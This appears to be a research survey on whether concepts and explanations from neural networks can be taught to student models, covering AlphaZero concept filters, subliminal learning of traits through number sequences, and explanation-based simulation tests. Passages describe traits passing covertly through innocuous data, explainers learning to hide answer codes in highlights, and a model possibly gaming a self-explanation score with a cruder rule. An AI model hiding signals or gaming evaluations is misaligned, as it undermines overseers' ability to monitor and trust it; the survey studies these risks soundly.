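The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both. Schut and colleagues write that these steps "ensure that the discovered concepts are useful and meaningful", but a filter this strict can also select candidates that did well by chance.

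Suppose none of the 1,000 candidates has any specific teaching value, and the measured advantage over random lessons varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best 24 would still show advantages of about 20 points or more, averaging above 23. If the researchers tested those 24 again on new positions, the average would fall to about zero. Some of the real candidates probably do have specific teaching value, but the survivors' learning curves cannot show how many.

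It is also unclear why so many candidates were removed. Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6% to the rule that the student must agree with the teacher in fewer than 20% of positions. That rule selects a student, and the article's main text does not explain how it eliminates a concept or how much a student had to improve. Perhaps many candidates had no suitable student. Selecting for low agreement can also inflate the students' improvement, because a version of AlphaZero that happens to do unusually badly on a few positions will tend to recover with almost any further training. The student taught with random positions would recover too, so this effect would not create a difference between the two students.

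Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, show how much selection can raise a score. They asked eight language models to explain why one chess move was better than another, using motifs written as short computer programs that return true or false for a position. They tested each motif on 24 unseen positions, and the average score was 0.079 out of 1. When they used the test results to pick the best of the motifs (up to three) that each model had offered for a starting position, the average rose to 0.164, and when they picked the best across all eight models, it rose to 0.429. The motifs were the same throughout. Some of the chosen ones were better, but each score was based on groups of eight positions, so luck must account for part of the rise. Press and Golubev present these figures as upper limits and keep them separate from their main results.

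The usual remedy is a third set of prototypes, used for neither teaching nor selection. Schut and colleagues describe only two sets. They later gave grandmasters new puzzles from some of the concepts that passed selection, but this tested whether people could learn the concepts, not whether the student network's gains would recur on new prototypes.

Another remedy is to measure how often the filter passes worthless candidates. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) does this for a different sense of teachability, in which a task is teachable if a language model's error on unseen examples depends on how much of that task its training data contained. The researchers compare nine training runs, then shuffle the amounts among the runs 2,000 times. They record a detection only if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a relationship as strong as the observed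 one. Because 5% of worthless tasks would still pass, they also report counts adjusted for the number of tasks tested.

For AlphaZero, one could randomly swap preferred and rejected lines, compute new vectors, and run them through the whole procedure. If 1,000 scrambled candidates produced 20 survivors, compared with 24 from the real candidates, most of the real survivors would probably be accidents. If the scrambled candidates produced only one, the filter would be much more trustworthy. This test is more demanding than a comparison with random vectors, because the scrambled vectors have also been through the optimisation.

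### The novelty filter

A teachable concept may still be one that people already know, such as a passed pawn. To filter out such concepts, Schut and colleagues compare AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. They run positions from both collections through AlphaZero's network and record the activations. For each collection, they then use singular value decomposition to find a list of directions that together account for the activations. Finally, they test which list can reconstruct the concept vector more accurately.

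Let *h₁*, …, *hₖ* be *k* directions from the human games and *a₁*, …, *aₖ* the same number from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is

min over *β* of ‖*v* − Σ *βᵢhᵢ*‖² − min over *γ* of ‖*v* − Σ *γᵢaᵢ*‖²

Linear regression finds the weights *β* and *γ* that best rebuild the vector. If the remaining error is 0.5 with the human directions and 0.3 with AlphaZero's, the score is 0.2. A concept passes only if its score is positive for every *k* the researchers try.

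Schut and colleagues had already found that AlphaZero's games span slightly more directions than human games in the two layers they searched. With 17,184 positions, the counts were 8,269 for AlphaZero and 7,857 for humans in one layer, and 6,771 and 6,544 in the other, differences of about 5% and 3%. The raw positions spanned almost the same number of directions (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans), so a greater variety of positions does not explain the differences. Schut and colleagues take the extra directions as evidence that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts absent from human games.

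This is a weak test of whether people know an idea. A plan that every grandmaster understands but rarely gets to play could have a positive score. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's games, which may be enough to make them fit those games slightly better. Nearly three quarters of the candidates that reached this filter passed it, but that figure is hard to interpret without the rate for scrambled vectors. The filter also doesn't test whether a concept that is new to people plays any part in AlphaZero's decisions.

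### Whether AlphaZero uses the concepts

The evidence that AlphaZero uses the concept is much weaker than the evidence that the concept can be taught. The concept vector separates positions in lines that AlphaZero favors from positions in lines it rejects. These positions come later in the game than the one in which AlphaZero has to choose a move, so their activations are not the ones the network produces for that earlier position. The vector may capture a typical result of good moves that has no effect on how the network selects them. For example, winning lines may often lead to more space on the board, even if the network recommends the moves for tactical reasons.

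Amplification tests this causally. The researcher pushes the network's activations in the direction of the concept vector and checks whether its choice of move changes as expected from the concept. Schut and colleagues include such an experiment in their 2023 preprint, but only with themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess positions that people have grouped by strategic idea. These themes come with labels and correct moves, so researchers can predict what the push should do, whereas the newly discovered concepts have no such labels.

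Success with a familiar theme would show that the method can produce vectors that influence AlphaZero's play, but not that the vectors it finds without labels also do so. Labels let researchers combine many positions that share a known idea, while a discovered vector may rest on the search from a single position. The preprint reports no amplification test for the discovered concepts, and the journal article's main text reports no amplification tests at all.

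In the thesis, Schut lists verifying that concepts influence a model's behaviour as a separate stage of interpretability research, between locating a concept and translating it for people. One could test the new concepts this way by amplifying a discovered vector in held-out prototypes and checking whether AlphaZero gives its own preferred move a higher probability, then weakening the vector and checking whether that probability falls. Repeating the changes with random vectors of equal length would show how much any disturbance of that size affects play.

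### Other ways to teach a network

More recent experiments have moved away from the AlphaZero design. Press and Golubev use a learner that has almost nothing in common with the engine it learns from. They sample sets of ten motifs and, for each set, fit a linear model that predicts the evaluation of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, using only whether each motif is present in a position. The model learns one weight per motif from 200,000 positions. They then test the model on pairs of unseen continuations and count how often it scores the continuation that begins with Stockfish's best move higher. Sets of motifs that had generalised better to new positions also agreed with Stockfish more often.

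A learner this simple cannot contain much chess knowledge of its own, so any success is easier to credit to the motifs. Press and Golubev also test each motif on "nearby negatives", positions that share their first moves with a good continuation but come after a later mistake has thrown the advantage away. A motif such as "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the original good and bad positions perfectly and still hold in every nearby negative, which shows that it has little to do with the advantage. The AlphaZero study has no comparable test. However, the motifs come from language models, not from Stockfish's activations, and Press and Golubev say they are not trying to reproduce the engine's internal reasoning.

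Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, come closer to teaching the concept itself. They train a student so that its activations organise a set of concepts much as the teacher's do. They first score each concept by how much a simple classifier, predicting it from the activations, reduces the loss compared with always making the same guess. If half the images contain water, the best constant guess has a loss of 0.693, so a classifier with a loss of 0.193 gives water a score of 0.5. They then remove one concept from the activations and measure how much the other scores fall. If removing "boat" lowers the score for water from 0.5 to 0.3, the interaction between boat and water is 1 − 0.3/0.5, or 0.4.

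The student's training target combines these strengths and interactions. With this method, concepts became easier to predict from the student's activations, by up to 5.54 points, while the student's accuracy on its main task improved or stayed competitive. The benefit extended to concepts that Pont and Garth had left out of the target. Their experiment measures whether the student comes to encode the concept, which agreement on chess moves cannot show. It does not test whether the teacher uses the concept, and a student could learn to encode an irrelevant property such as brightness in the same way.

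Matching a teacher's activations can also harm a student. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026) reports a robotics experiment in which four students learned to match the image features of one teacher, the vision network DINOv2. The researchers scored each network's features for behavioural structure, which is high when situations with similar features call for similar movements. The two students that scored lower than the teacher became more successful at their tasks, and the two that scored higher became less successful. The teacher's features were the same in all four cases, so an experiment with only one student could have suggested either that those features were worth teaching or that they were not.

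## Students that learn more than the examples show

A student can improve after a lesson even if the examples never showed the concept. The clearest cases come from subliminal learning in language models, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025, with their experiments published in *Nature* in 2026. This threatens teaching tests because they credit a student's gain to whatever was added to the lessons from the finding.

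### A preference passed on through numbers

In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. A typical request gives five three-digit numbers and asks for up to ten more, with no other text. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune (continue training) a student, which is a copy of the teacher's base model, on the remaining requests and replies. The student never receives the instruction about owls. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, and it often names the owl more frequently than it did before fine-tuning.

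The size of the effect depends heavily on the student's training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used different methods to train two students on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. One student named the cat in 87% of its answers and the other in 3%.

Students often acquire something vaguer than the teacher's preference. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. When asked for an animal they love, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of their answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%, against 8% for the original model, so the students had mostly picked up the topic. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how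 much 30 possible answers gained in probability. In 75% of 900 evaluations, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer through numbers between models that had started from different weights, and they offered a mathematical reason. The core of the argument takes only a few steps. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by Δ. Take an input that has nothing to do with that training, and let *J* list how much the output on this input changes when each weight goes up by one unit. If Δ is small, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *J* · Δ. The student reduces the difference by gradient descent, with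 a learning rate η, so its weights change by

step = η (*J* · Δ) *J*

Multiplying this step by Δ shows whether it agrees in direction with the teacher's own change:

Δ · step = η (*J* · Δ)²

A square is never negative, so the student's step never points away from the direction the teacher moved in training, whatever the input, including a list of numbers.

Suppose a network has two weights, with Δ = (3, 1), *J* = (1, 1) and η = 0.1. The outputs differ by 4, and the student's weights change by (0.4, 0.4), which brings both closer to the teacher's. If the student's first weight had started 8 units above the teacher's starting value, the gap between student and teacher would be (−5, 1), the outputs would differ by −4, and the student's weights would change by (−0.4, −0.4). The student would still get better at matching the outputs, but its weights would move in the opposite direction to the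 teacher's training.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a related result for a network that reads handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs, and the teacher is trained only on the ten digit outputs. The student learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it then recognises digits much better than chance. Both sets of outputs depend on the same earlier layers, so training the teacher on digits changes its extra outputs, and copying those changes the student's earlier layers. The strict guarantee covers only a single training step on a single example, although Li and colleagues argue that part of the alignment between student and teacher survives over many steps.

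### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the two models need to share. They mainly used Pythia, a family of small open language models with versions that differ in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Some published versions that were supposed to have different starting weights turned out to have the same ones, so the researchers trained new versions.

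Each teacher, fine-tuned to prefer one animal, generated number sequences, and students trained on 10,000 of them. Control students trained on numbers from the same base model without the preference. The gain is the probability a student assigns to the animal's name minus the probability a control student assigns to it. The table counts only runs in which the student's probability exceeded every control student's.

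| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, another model family | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, data, size or architecture, but it was far stronger within the same model. The medians overstate transfer in the weaker conditions because they leave out runs that failed to beat the controls. Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation. When both starting weights and data order differed, 5,010 runs beat every control, while chance alone would produce more than 586 such runs only one time in twenty. A few of these runs showed large effects, with gains of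 up to 61 points. The contrast was smaller within the OLMo family, where the median was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 for models that differed in both starting weights and training data.

A second set of experiments used soft labels, meaning the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word or word fragment. The student wrote continuations of ordinary text, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's at each point. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and students from the teacher's own model had no consistent advantage. One likely reason is that soft labels include the probability of the animal's name even where the text never mentions an animal. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal names from a version of this training that used only the teacher's most likely words, transfer within the same model fell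 sharply but did not vanish, and transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one almost disappeared. Much of the soft-label effect therefore seems to come from the probabilities of these names, which researchers can identify and remove.

Models also differ in how well they pass on a preference and how well they acquire one. Tang and colleagues paired versions of Pythia saved at different points in a 143,000-step training run. In the soft-label experiments, a version saved after 2,000 steps could pass a preference to much later versions. Teachers from late in training had stronger preferences but passed almost nothing to the version saved at 2,000 steps. The ability to acquire a preference appeared between 2,000 and 4,000 steps. With number sequences, it became strong much later, at different times in different models. A student that fails to pick up a trait may therefore be from too early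 in training, and the same teacher might succeed with a later version.

### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the instruction to love owls acts much like a single vector added to the teacher's activations. They calculate this vector as the average difference between activations under that instruction and under a neutral one. With the vector added and no instruction, the teacher produced number sequences that passed on the trait, and removing the vector while keeping the instruction eliminated nearly all the effect. Students learned a similar vector during training, and undoing the change along it removed more than half the trait-related behaviour.

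This account also explains why transfer works best between related models. The vector that makes a model talk about owls also shifts its choice of numbers, in ways specific to that model. A student built from the same model can reproduce the shift by learning the vector, and it then acquires the preference for owls too. In a different model, another vector would produce those numbers. Blank and colleagues found that students learned to imitate even random vectors with no recognisable meaning when a teacher's activations contained them.

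These interventions are strong evidence that a vector carries the trait in the two models tested. How well the vector predicts transfer is less certain. Among 102 Pythia teachers that preferred dogs, Tang and colleagues found a strong correlation between the vector's effect and transfer, but the correlation disappeared once they accounted for how strongly each teacher preferred dogs.

A second explanation is that the transfer comes from the training method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices. The rank, their shared dimension, limits how many directions the change can take. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when training could change every weight freely. Transfer also depended on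 the surrounding text. One student, trained under an instruction that called it ChatGPT, named the wolf in 98% of its answers under the same instruction, but in only 1% when the instruction called it Qwen, the model's real name.

The claim about rank did not hold up. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the peak disappeared and transfer was strongest at rank 1. Training every weight also passed on the preference strongly once the student had 500,000 sequences, so LoRA makes transfer much easier but isn't required for it. Separately, the sensitivity to surrounding text means that testing a student with a single prompt can give a very misleading picture of what it has acquired.

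According to the third account, a teacher that loves owls might produce some numbers more often, and those numbers might be linked to owls inside the model. Tang and colleagues tested this by replacing every number in a set of sequences with one drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher began a reply with each number. These artificial sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in three Pythia models and 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. When the researchers kept the shape of the distribution but reassigned the frequencies to other numbers, transfer fell close to the control level in five of six comparisons.

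Shuffling a teacher's numbers across its replies preserves their frequencies but greatly reduced transfer in several larger models, so frequencies cannot be the whole explanation. In those models, the signal seems to depend on where a number occurs. Schrodi and colleagues traced it to divergence tokens, the rare places where teachers with different preferences would continue a sequence differently. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that five tokens in an average sequence accounted for about 67% of the difference that an owl preference made to the sequence's probability.

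The accounts based on frequencies and divergence tokens describe where the signal is in the data, while the vector account describes what the student learns from it, so they can all be true.

### Why a related student is a risk

None of these experiments taught a concept that researchers had found inside a network, so applying their results to concept lessons is an inference. They suggest that a student related to its teacher is the least reliable test of what a lesson contains, because it can respond to details of the teacher's outputs that would mean little to another learner.

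The AlphaZero student is an earlier version of its teacher, and Δ is everything that the teacher's later training changed. The derivation above assumes a small Δ and may hold poorly for a change this large. If it holds even roughly, training the student to match the teacher on any positions would pull the student towards the teacher, and the student could improve on a concept's positions without learning the concept from the lessons. Fixing the student in advance prevents the private codes of jointly trained pairs but does not reduce this pull.

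The effect may well be small. Chess concepts are more complicated than a liking for owls, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that an instructed teacher failed to pass on the idea that AI is superior to humans. Even simple preferences transferred meaningfully in only one of the four models it tested. Training that changes every weight, the usual way to train a small chess network, needed far more number sequences than AlphaZero's student had lessons.

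However, AlphaZero's lessons use soft labels, which need much less material. With a few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, Tang and colleagues got about 90% of the transfer they got from 20,000. According to Amjith and colleagues, other researchers have also passed on a capability this way, predicting the outputs of a random network. The risk for a chess lesson is therefore hard to estimate without measuring it.

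Amjith and colleagues trained 56 students on numbers from teachers that favoured various animals, colours, patterns and objects. In 53 of them, the activations for unrelated photographs moved towards those for photographs of the teacher's topic, although the lessons contained no images. A student can thus encode a concept more strongly without seeing an example that displays it, so looking inside the student would not settle whether it learned the concept from what the examples show.

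Comparing a student taught on prototypes with one taught on random positions from the same teacher addresses much of the worry. Both students start from the same weights and learn to match the same teacher's probabilities, so any general pull towards the teacher affects both, and the comparison subtracts it. It removes the pull completely only if the pull is equally strong in both sets of lessons. Positions chosen because a concept matters in them may well contain more of the signal behind the pull if that signal sits in the few places where a trait changes the output, as it does in number sequences. If the pull adds 5 points of agreement after random lessons and 12 after prototypes, the comparison removes only 5, and the other 7 are wrongly attributed to the examples.

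### Controls that would separate the two

A placebo teacher is a copy of the teacher given equivalent training without the trait. For their soft-label experiments, Tang and colleagues made biased teachers by fine-tuning models on about 8,000 invented documents in which people are fond of bears. They made the placebo teachers by fine-tuning the same base models in the same way on documents that replaced the bears with neutral details, such as a lighthouse on a team badge. The researchers matched the two collections in length and type of text, and used a list of some 800 words and two automated judges to remove any mention of animals. They counted only the transfer beyond what a placebo teacher produced.

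A researcher could remove a concept vector from AlphaZero's activations while it labels the prototypes, much as Blank and colleagues did with owls. This would be easier than retraining AlphaZero without the concept. The test would still score students against the unaltered AlphaZero. If students of the altered teacher improved as much as students of the unaltered one, the encoding along that vector contributed little to the lessons. Removing a random vector would serve as the comparison, as with amplification.

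An unrelated student, with different starting weights and preferably a different design, is much less likely to respond to the teacher's peculiarities. Using one is a good check when the lessons contain only the teacher's chosen moves, but a weaker check when they include its full probabilities, since these passed preferences between different models too. One unrelated student is not enough to show that nothing passes. Tang and colleagues found that their smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one they tried, up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little from any of them.

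Hard labels give the student only the teacher's chosen move, without the probabilities of the alternatives. In a position with 35 legal moves, one move can convey at most about five bits of information, so fifty lessons can carry little hidden information. Hard labels reduce the risk but don't remove it, because the owl experiments also used them, though with thousands of sequences. They also discard legitimate information, such as whether a second move was almost as good.

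A more radical step is to have an independent source relabel the examples. Stockfish or a grandmaster could choose the moves for AlphaZero's prototypes, so that AlphaZero only selected the positions. Relabelling should disrupt most hidden signals. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that, in earlier work, shuffling the numbers in a reply or paraphrasing text was enough to destroy them. The test would also need to use the independent source's moves as its answer key, so it would measure whether the positions teach good chess rather than AlphaZero's chess.

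Selecting examples can still pass on a trait even when the model writes none of the training text. Feng and colleagues also studied logit-linear selection, which uses existing pairs of answers to a question, one preferred and one rejected. The method scores each pair by how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" increases the model's own preference for the first answer over the second. Students trained on the highest-scoring pairs acquired the liking for owls. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that such effects also reach different student models. Choosing prototypes by a concept vector is a similar operation, so it could pass on a trait in the same way, and neither relabelling nor an unrelated student would rule this out. This is another reason to choose the control lessons with a random vector.

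Researchers can also examine the lessons directly. Hu and colleagues searched for the instruction that would make a set of number sequences most probable, and 18 of the 20 instructions they recovered named the teacher's favourite animal. The search sometimes succeeded even when the student had learned nothing from the data. The absence of a trait in the student is therefore weak evidence that the lessons are free of it.

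## Training a student with and without explanations

The chess lessons used a concept vector to choose examples. Pruthi and colleagues instead test explanations that come with each example, such as highlighted words in film reviews. They train two students on the same reviews and a network's answers to them, but give only one student the explanations. Neither student gets explanations when it predicts the network's answers to new reviews.

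### How the measure works

The simulation accuracy of a student *S* for a teacher *T* is

A(*S*, *T*) = E[ 1( *S*(*x*) = *T*(*x*) ) ]

The inner term counts matching answers, as in the chess agreement score, and E averages it over unseen inputs *x*. Let *S*ₑ be the student that studied explanations and *S*₀ the one that did not. The value of the explanations is then

gain = A(*S*ₑ, *T*) − A(*S*₀, *T*)

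If the two students match the teacher on 850 and 820 of 1,000 new reviews, the gain is 3 percentage points.

The student can learn from highlighted words in two ways. One method trains its attention, the weights a network gives to different words as it gathers information from a text. If an explanation highlights ten words, training pushes the student to spread its attention evenly over those ten, and the penalty is the KL divergence between its attention and that even spread. The other method, multitask learning, also trains the student to predict which words are highlighted.

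Withholding explanations during the test prevents label leakage, in which an explanation reveals the answer without describing how the model reached it. Suppose a method highlights the first word of every review that the teacher rates as positive and the second word of every review that it rates as negative. A student that received these highlights during the test could score 100% without reading the reviews. The highlights should be useless under Pruthi and colleagues' rules, because the student already has the teacher's answers during training and gets no highlights during the test.

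This rule would still let a method attach all the teacher's weights to the training examples. A student with the same architecture could copy the weights, keep them after the explanations were removed, and match the teacher on every input. Pruthi and colleagues grant that the weights are in a sense a complete explanation, but people could learn very little from them. The researchers therefore accept only formats that people can read, such as highlighted words, and include students with other architectures, which cannot simply copy the weights.

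### Results with film reviews

The researchers began with highlights made by people, who had marked the passages that would persuade someone to see the film or to avoid it. With 600 reviews, these highlights raised the student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, and with 1,200 reviews from 81.1% to 84.0%. The more highlights the researchers removed at random, the worse the student did (correlation of −0.72). Students can therefore learn from highlights, and learn more from better ones.

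The next teacher was BERT, a standard language model of the time, which classified 93.5% of reviews correctly. Seven methods each highlighted a tenth of the words. LIME alters the text many times and fits a simple linear model to the teacher's answers. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. The attention method uses the teacher's attention weights. The table gives simulation accuracy for two students. One was a BERT model that learned through its attention. The other was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, and it was trained by multitask learning.

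| Highlights during training | BERT, 1,000 reviews | BERT, 2,000 reviews | LSTM, 4,000 reviews | LSTM, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% | 71.1% | 85.1% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 92.4% | 75.8% | 86.4% |
| Code for the answer | 82.8% | 88.3% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% | 77.1% | 87.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% | 78.8% | 87.3% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 95.2% | 78.1% | 88.3% |

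Pruthi and colleagues rank attention as the most effective method, followed by integrated gradients. The code for the answer made the BERT student much worse, and they conclude that such tricks do not beat the no-highlights control. The LSTM's results are less clear. With 4,000 reviews, attention raised its accuracy by 7.0 points, but random words raised it by 4.7 and the code by 6.3. The extra task seems to help this student almost regardless of what it has to predict. Random words are therefore a better control for the LSTM than no highlights, and attention beats them by only 2.3 points.

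Gains also shrink as the student gets more data. In a separate test, students learned to imitate a network that answers questions from a passage. Explanations improved their score by 7.9 points with 250 examples and 2.9 points with 4,000, and made no difference with 16,000. With enough examples, a student can apparently learn the same things from the teacher's answers alone, so a gain of zero may be due to plentiful data rather than bad explanations.

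The researchers compared rankings of the methods using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of methods the same way and −1 if they order every pair in opposite ways. Across different students and ways of using the explanations, τ averaged 0.52, which corresponds to agreement on 76% of pairs if there are no ties.

Agreement with two older measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, was lower, at 0.39. Sufficiency is how much the teacher's output changes when it receives only the highlighted words, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when those words are removed, so higher is better. LIME scored best on both, although it was one of the weakest methods for teaching BERT students. These measures come closer to testing the use claim, because they are based on how the teacher's output changes when its input is changed. However, a review with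 most of its words missing is unlike anything the teacher trained on, and that alone could change its output. LIME also builds its explanations from altered text, so the comparison probably favours it.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods that map how much each source word contributed to each word of a translation. They also trained a separate network to reconstruct the maps. The better this network identified the three most important source words for each translated word, the more a method's maps helped students, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 across methods. Attention maps were the easiest to reconstruct, which may partly explain their success.

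Unlike Pruthi and colleagues' students, these students kept the maps during the test. The best maps raised the similarity between the students' French–English translations and the teacher's from 53.4 to 83.0 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlapping phrases. But the researchers had computed each map from the translation the student had to produce. A map has one column for each word or word fragment of that translation, so it reveals at least the length of the answer. In a similar experiment with human translations, random maps lowered the students' scores, so the real maps contained useful information, but some of it may have leaked from the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call the setting idealised and use the scores only to compare methods.

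### People in the student's place

Pruthi and colleagues also tested 30 crowdworkers, split into three groups that saw words highlighted by LIME, by attention or at random. Each person read 40 reviews with explanations of the teacher's answers, then guessed its answers to 20 reviews without explanations. The teacher misjudged half the reviews, so, as in Poché and colleagues' test, a person who simply judged the reviews correctly would have scored about 50%. On average, people scored 68% with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random highlights.

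None of these differences was statistically significant. Even the gap between random words and attention had a p-value of 0.14, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 14% of the time. Scores varied widely within small groups, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also had no group without highlights, so it cannot show whether highlights helped. Still, it does not support the idea that the methods that work best for networks also work best for people.

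One likely reason for the difference in results is that the student networks studied at least 1,000 reviews, while the crowdworkers studied 40 and already had their own ideas about what makes a review positive. Pruthi and colleagues suggest letting people query the model with inputs they choose, so that they can test their guesses about it. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) adds that the automated test was never meant to reproduce the conditions of a human study, and cites the differing results as confirmation.

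### Optimising explanations for teaching

If the gain measures the quality of an explanation, researchers can search for the explanations that maximise it. Pruthi and colleagues proposed this, and Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, carried it out. Their explainer has adjustable settings *φ*. For any choice of *φ*, training gives the student the weights

*θ*\*(*φ*) = the *θ* that minimises [ simulation loss + *β* · explanation loss ]

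The simulation loss measures how far the student's answers are from the teacher's. The explanation loss measures how far explanations extracted from the student are from those that the explainer extracts from the teacher, and *β* sets its importance. The best settings for the explainer are then

*φ*\* = the *φ* that minimises the simulation loss of the student with weights *θ*\*(*φ*) on other cases, without explanations

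Doing this literally would require training a new student for every change in *φ*. Fernandes and colleagues instead update the student by one step, calculate how a small change in *φ* would affect its next step and the resulting errors, and adjust *φ* to reduce those errors. They repeat this many times with the same student and a fixed teacher.

The explainer combines attention weights from the teacher's heads, parallel units that each distribute attention differently. The film-review teacher had 48 heads, and *φ* determined the share of each. Many shares fell to zero. With 500 reviews, students reached 81.7% simulation accuracy without explanations, 83.0% with the average of all heads and 91.5% with the optimised mix. With 2,000 reviews, the figures were 84.8%, 90.1% and 92.8%. The benefit was much smaller for a network that sorts images into 100 categories. With 9,000 images, the optimised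 mix reached 85.96% and the plain average 85.92%.

Integrated gradients, which had done well in the earlier study, lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.8% with 1,000 film reviews. Fernandes and colleagues suggest this may be because they gave students a score for every word, while Pruthi and colleagues kept only the top tenth. If so, a method's gain depends partly on how researchers present its output to the student.

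The optimised explanations also matched passages that people had marked in film reviews more closely, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.68 for the average of all heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. This closer match makes them more natural to read but not necessarily more accurate about the teacher. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) separates faithfulness to the model's decision process from plausibility to readers and utility for a purpose. The optimisation directly improves only utility, and only for the student. Fernandes and colleagues warn against judging explanations by simulation accuracy alone.

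### When the test becomes the training target

Unlike a fixed method such as LIME, an optimised explainer can be rewarded for hiding messages in its highlights. Fernandes and colleagues describe earlier work by Treviso and Martins in which students saw the explanations during the test. Some explainers learned to signal the answer by highlighting only punctuation or very common words.

Withholding the highlights at test time prevents that code but not every code. There are about 10²⁷ ways to highlight 20 words in a 200-word review, so the highlights in one review can carry up to 90 bits of information. A very flexible explainer could use them to pass a student information about the teacher's weights, much as in the weight-copying trick, if the two had developed a shared code. The explainer with 48 settings can encode little this way. A more flexible one would need to be checked for private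 codes in the usual way, by training a second student separately.

More recent work uses a student's progress to train language models as teachers. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* by Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), the teacher receives a problem together with its solution and writes an explanation that connects them. In simplified form, its reward is

reward = ln *p*(solution | problem, explanation) − *λ* · KL(teacher, student)

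where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the solution. This term alone would reward an explanation that merely repeats the solution. The KL term therefore compares the probabilities that teacher and student give to each word of the explanation, when only the teacher has seen the solution. Suppose the explanation opens by announcing that the answer is 4. The teacher might have given "4" a probability near 1 and the student 0.01, which adds about ln(100), or 4.6, to the divergence at that word. A step that the student could have anticipated adds very little.

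Training on the explanations raised the average score of a model with 7 billion weights on three tests of mathematics and science from 39.2% to 49.5%, while training on reasoning written by much larger models raised it to 46.6%. But the teacher had the solution from the start, so its explanations can teach well without revealing anything about how it, or any other model, would compute the answer.

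*Self-CTRL* (2026) applies a similar target to language models that explain their own behaviour. It scores an explanation by how well a judge can use it to predict what the model does. One of its examples is a model that refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". The policy is poor, but an accurate description of it would help someone monitoring the model. If training can also change the behaviour, however, the score could rise because the model has adopted a cruder rule that is easier to describe. Training models to explain themselves also doesn't reliably help others predict them. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the trained explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones.

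### Hints about the task

Explanations can produce a gain even if they contain no information about the teacher, just as a chess coach could pick useful positions without looking inside AlphaZero. Highlights made by people who have never seen the BERT teacher would still show a student where reviewers express their opinions. The student would probably get better at judging reviews and so match the teacher more often, because the teacher is usually right.

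Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, repeated the two-student test with language models that answer questions about a passage. Both students wrote an answer and an explanation, but only one trained on the teacher's explanations. Training on short statements that named the most influential words or sentences changed exact agreement with the teacher by −1.0 to +0.2 points. Training on the teacher's step-by-step reasoning added 15.3 points when the teacher was Llama and 3.3 when it was Mistral. For Mistral, explanations written after the answer added 4.3 points, slightly more than reasoning written before it.

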